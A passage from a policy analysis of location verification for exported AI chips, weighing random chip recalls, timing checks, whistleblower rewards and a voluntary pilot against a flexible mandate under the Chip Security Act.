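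Some alternatives need less technology. Officials could pick chips at random and require the owner to deliver them to a US embassy within a day or two, an idea Avellar and Grunewald also rate as highly effective. If a tenth of a company's chips were missing and officials asked for 30, the chance of picking at least one missing chip would be

$$1 - 0.9^{30} \approx 0.96$$

CSET considers timing checks more robust than mailing in chips. In May 2026 the Senate passed a bill to reward whistleblowers who report illegal exports (Sen. Warner's office, *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China*, 2026). A whistleblower may also know who is using a chip, which a timing check cannot reveal. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) predicts that people will get around any single point of control and recommends several layers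 of control.

### A pilot or a mandate

CSET proposes that regulators start with a flexible rule that lets each company choose its own form of location verification. After a testing period, the bureau could make the best method compulsory or keep the rule flexible. The Chip Security Act is fairly close to this. It would require location verification within a year, but only through techniques that are "feasible and appropriate". It would also allow inspections in place of timing checks and postpone stronger mechanisms until after a study.

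The criticism that the mandate is premature is therefore mostly wrong about the March text, since companies could comply using existing methods. The greater danger is symbolic compliance. If Commerce accepted a company's own statement that its chips were where they should be, the law would add to the paperwork that is already the system's main weakness.

A voluntary pilot would avoid forcing an immature tool on anyone, but companies with nothing to hide would probably join while smugglers' customers stayed out. The pilot could therefore measure false alarms reasonably well but would provide little evidence of how many diverted chips the check catches. Nvidia's 100,000 monitored chips already amount to a large trial of this kind, but no results have been published. A flexible mandate would cover the suspicious buyers too. To learn from it, Commerce would have to record how many chips failed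 to reply, the reasons investigators found, and how many chips turned out to be in the wrong country. It would also have to let independent researchers examine the figures before it chose a permanent method.
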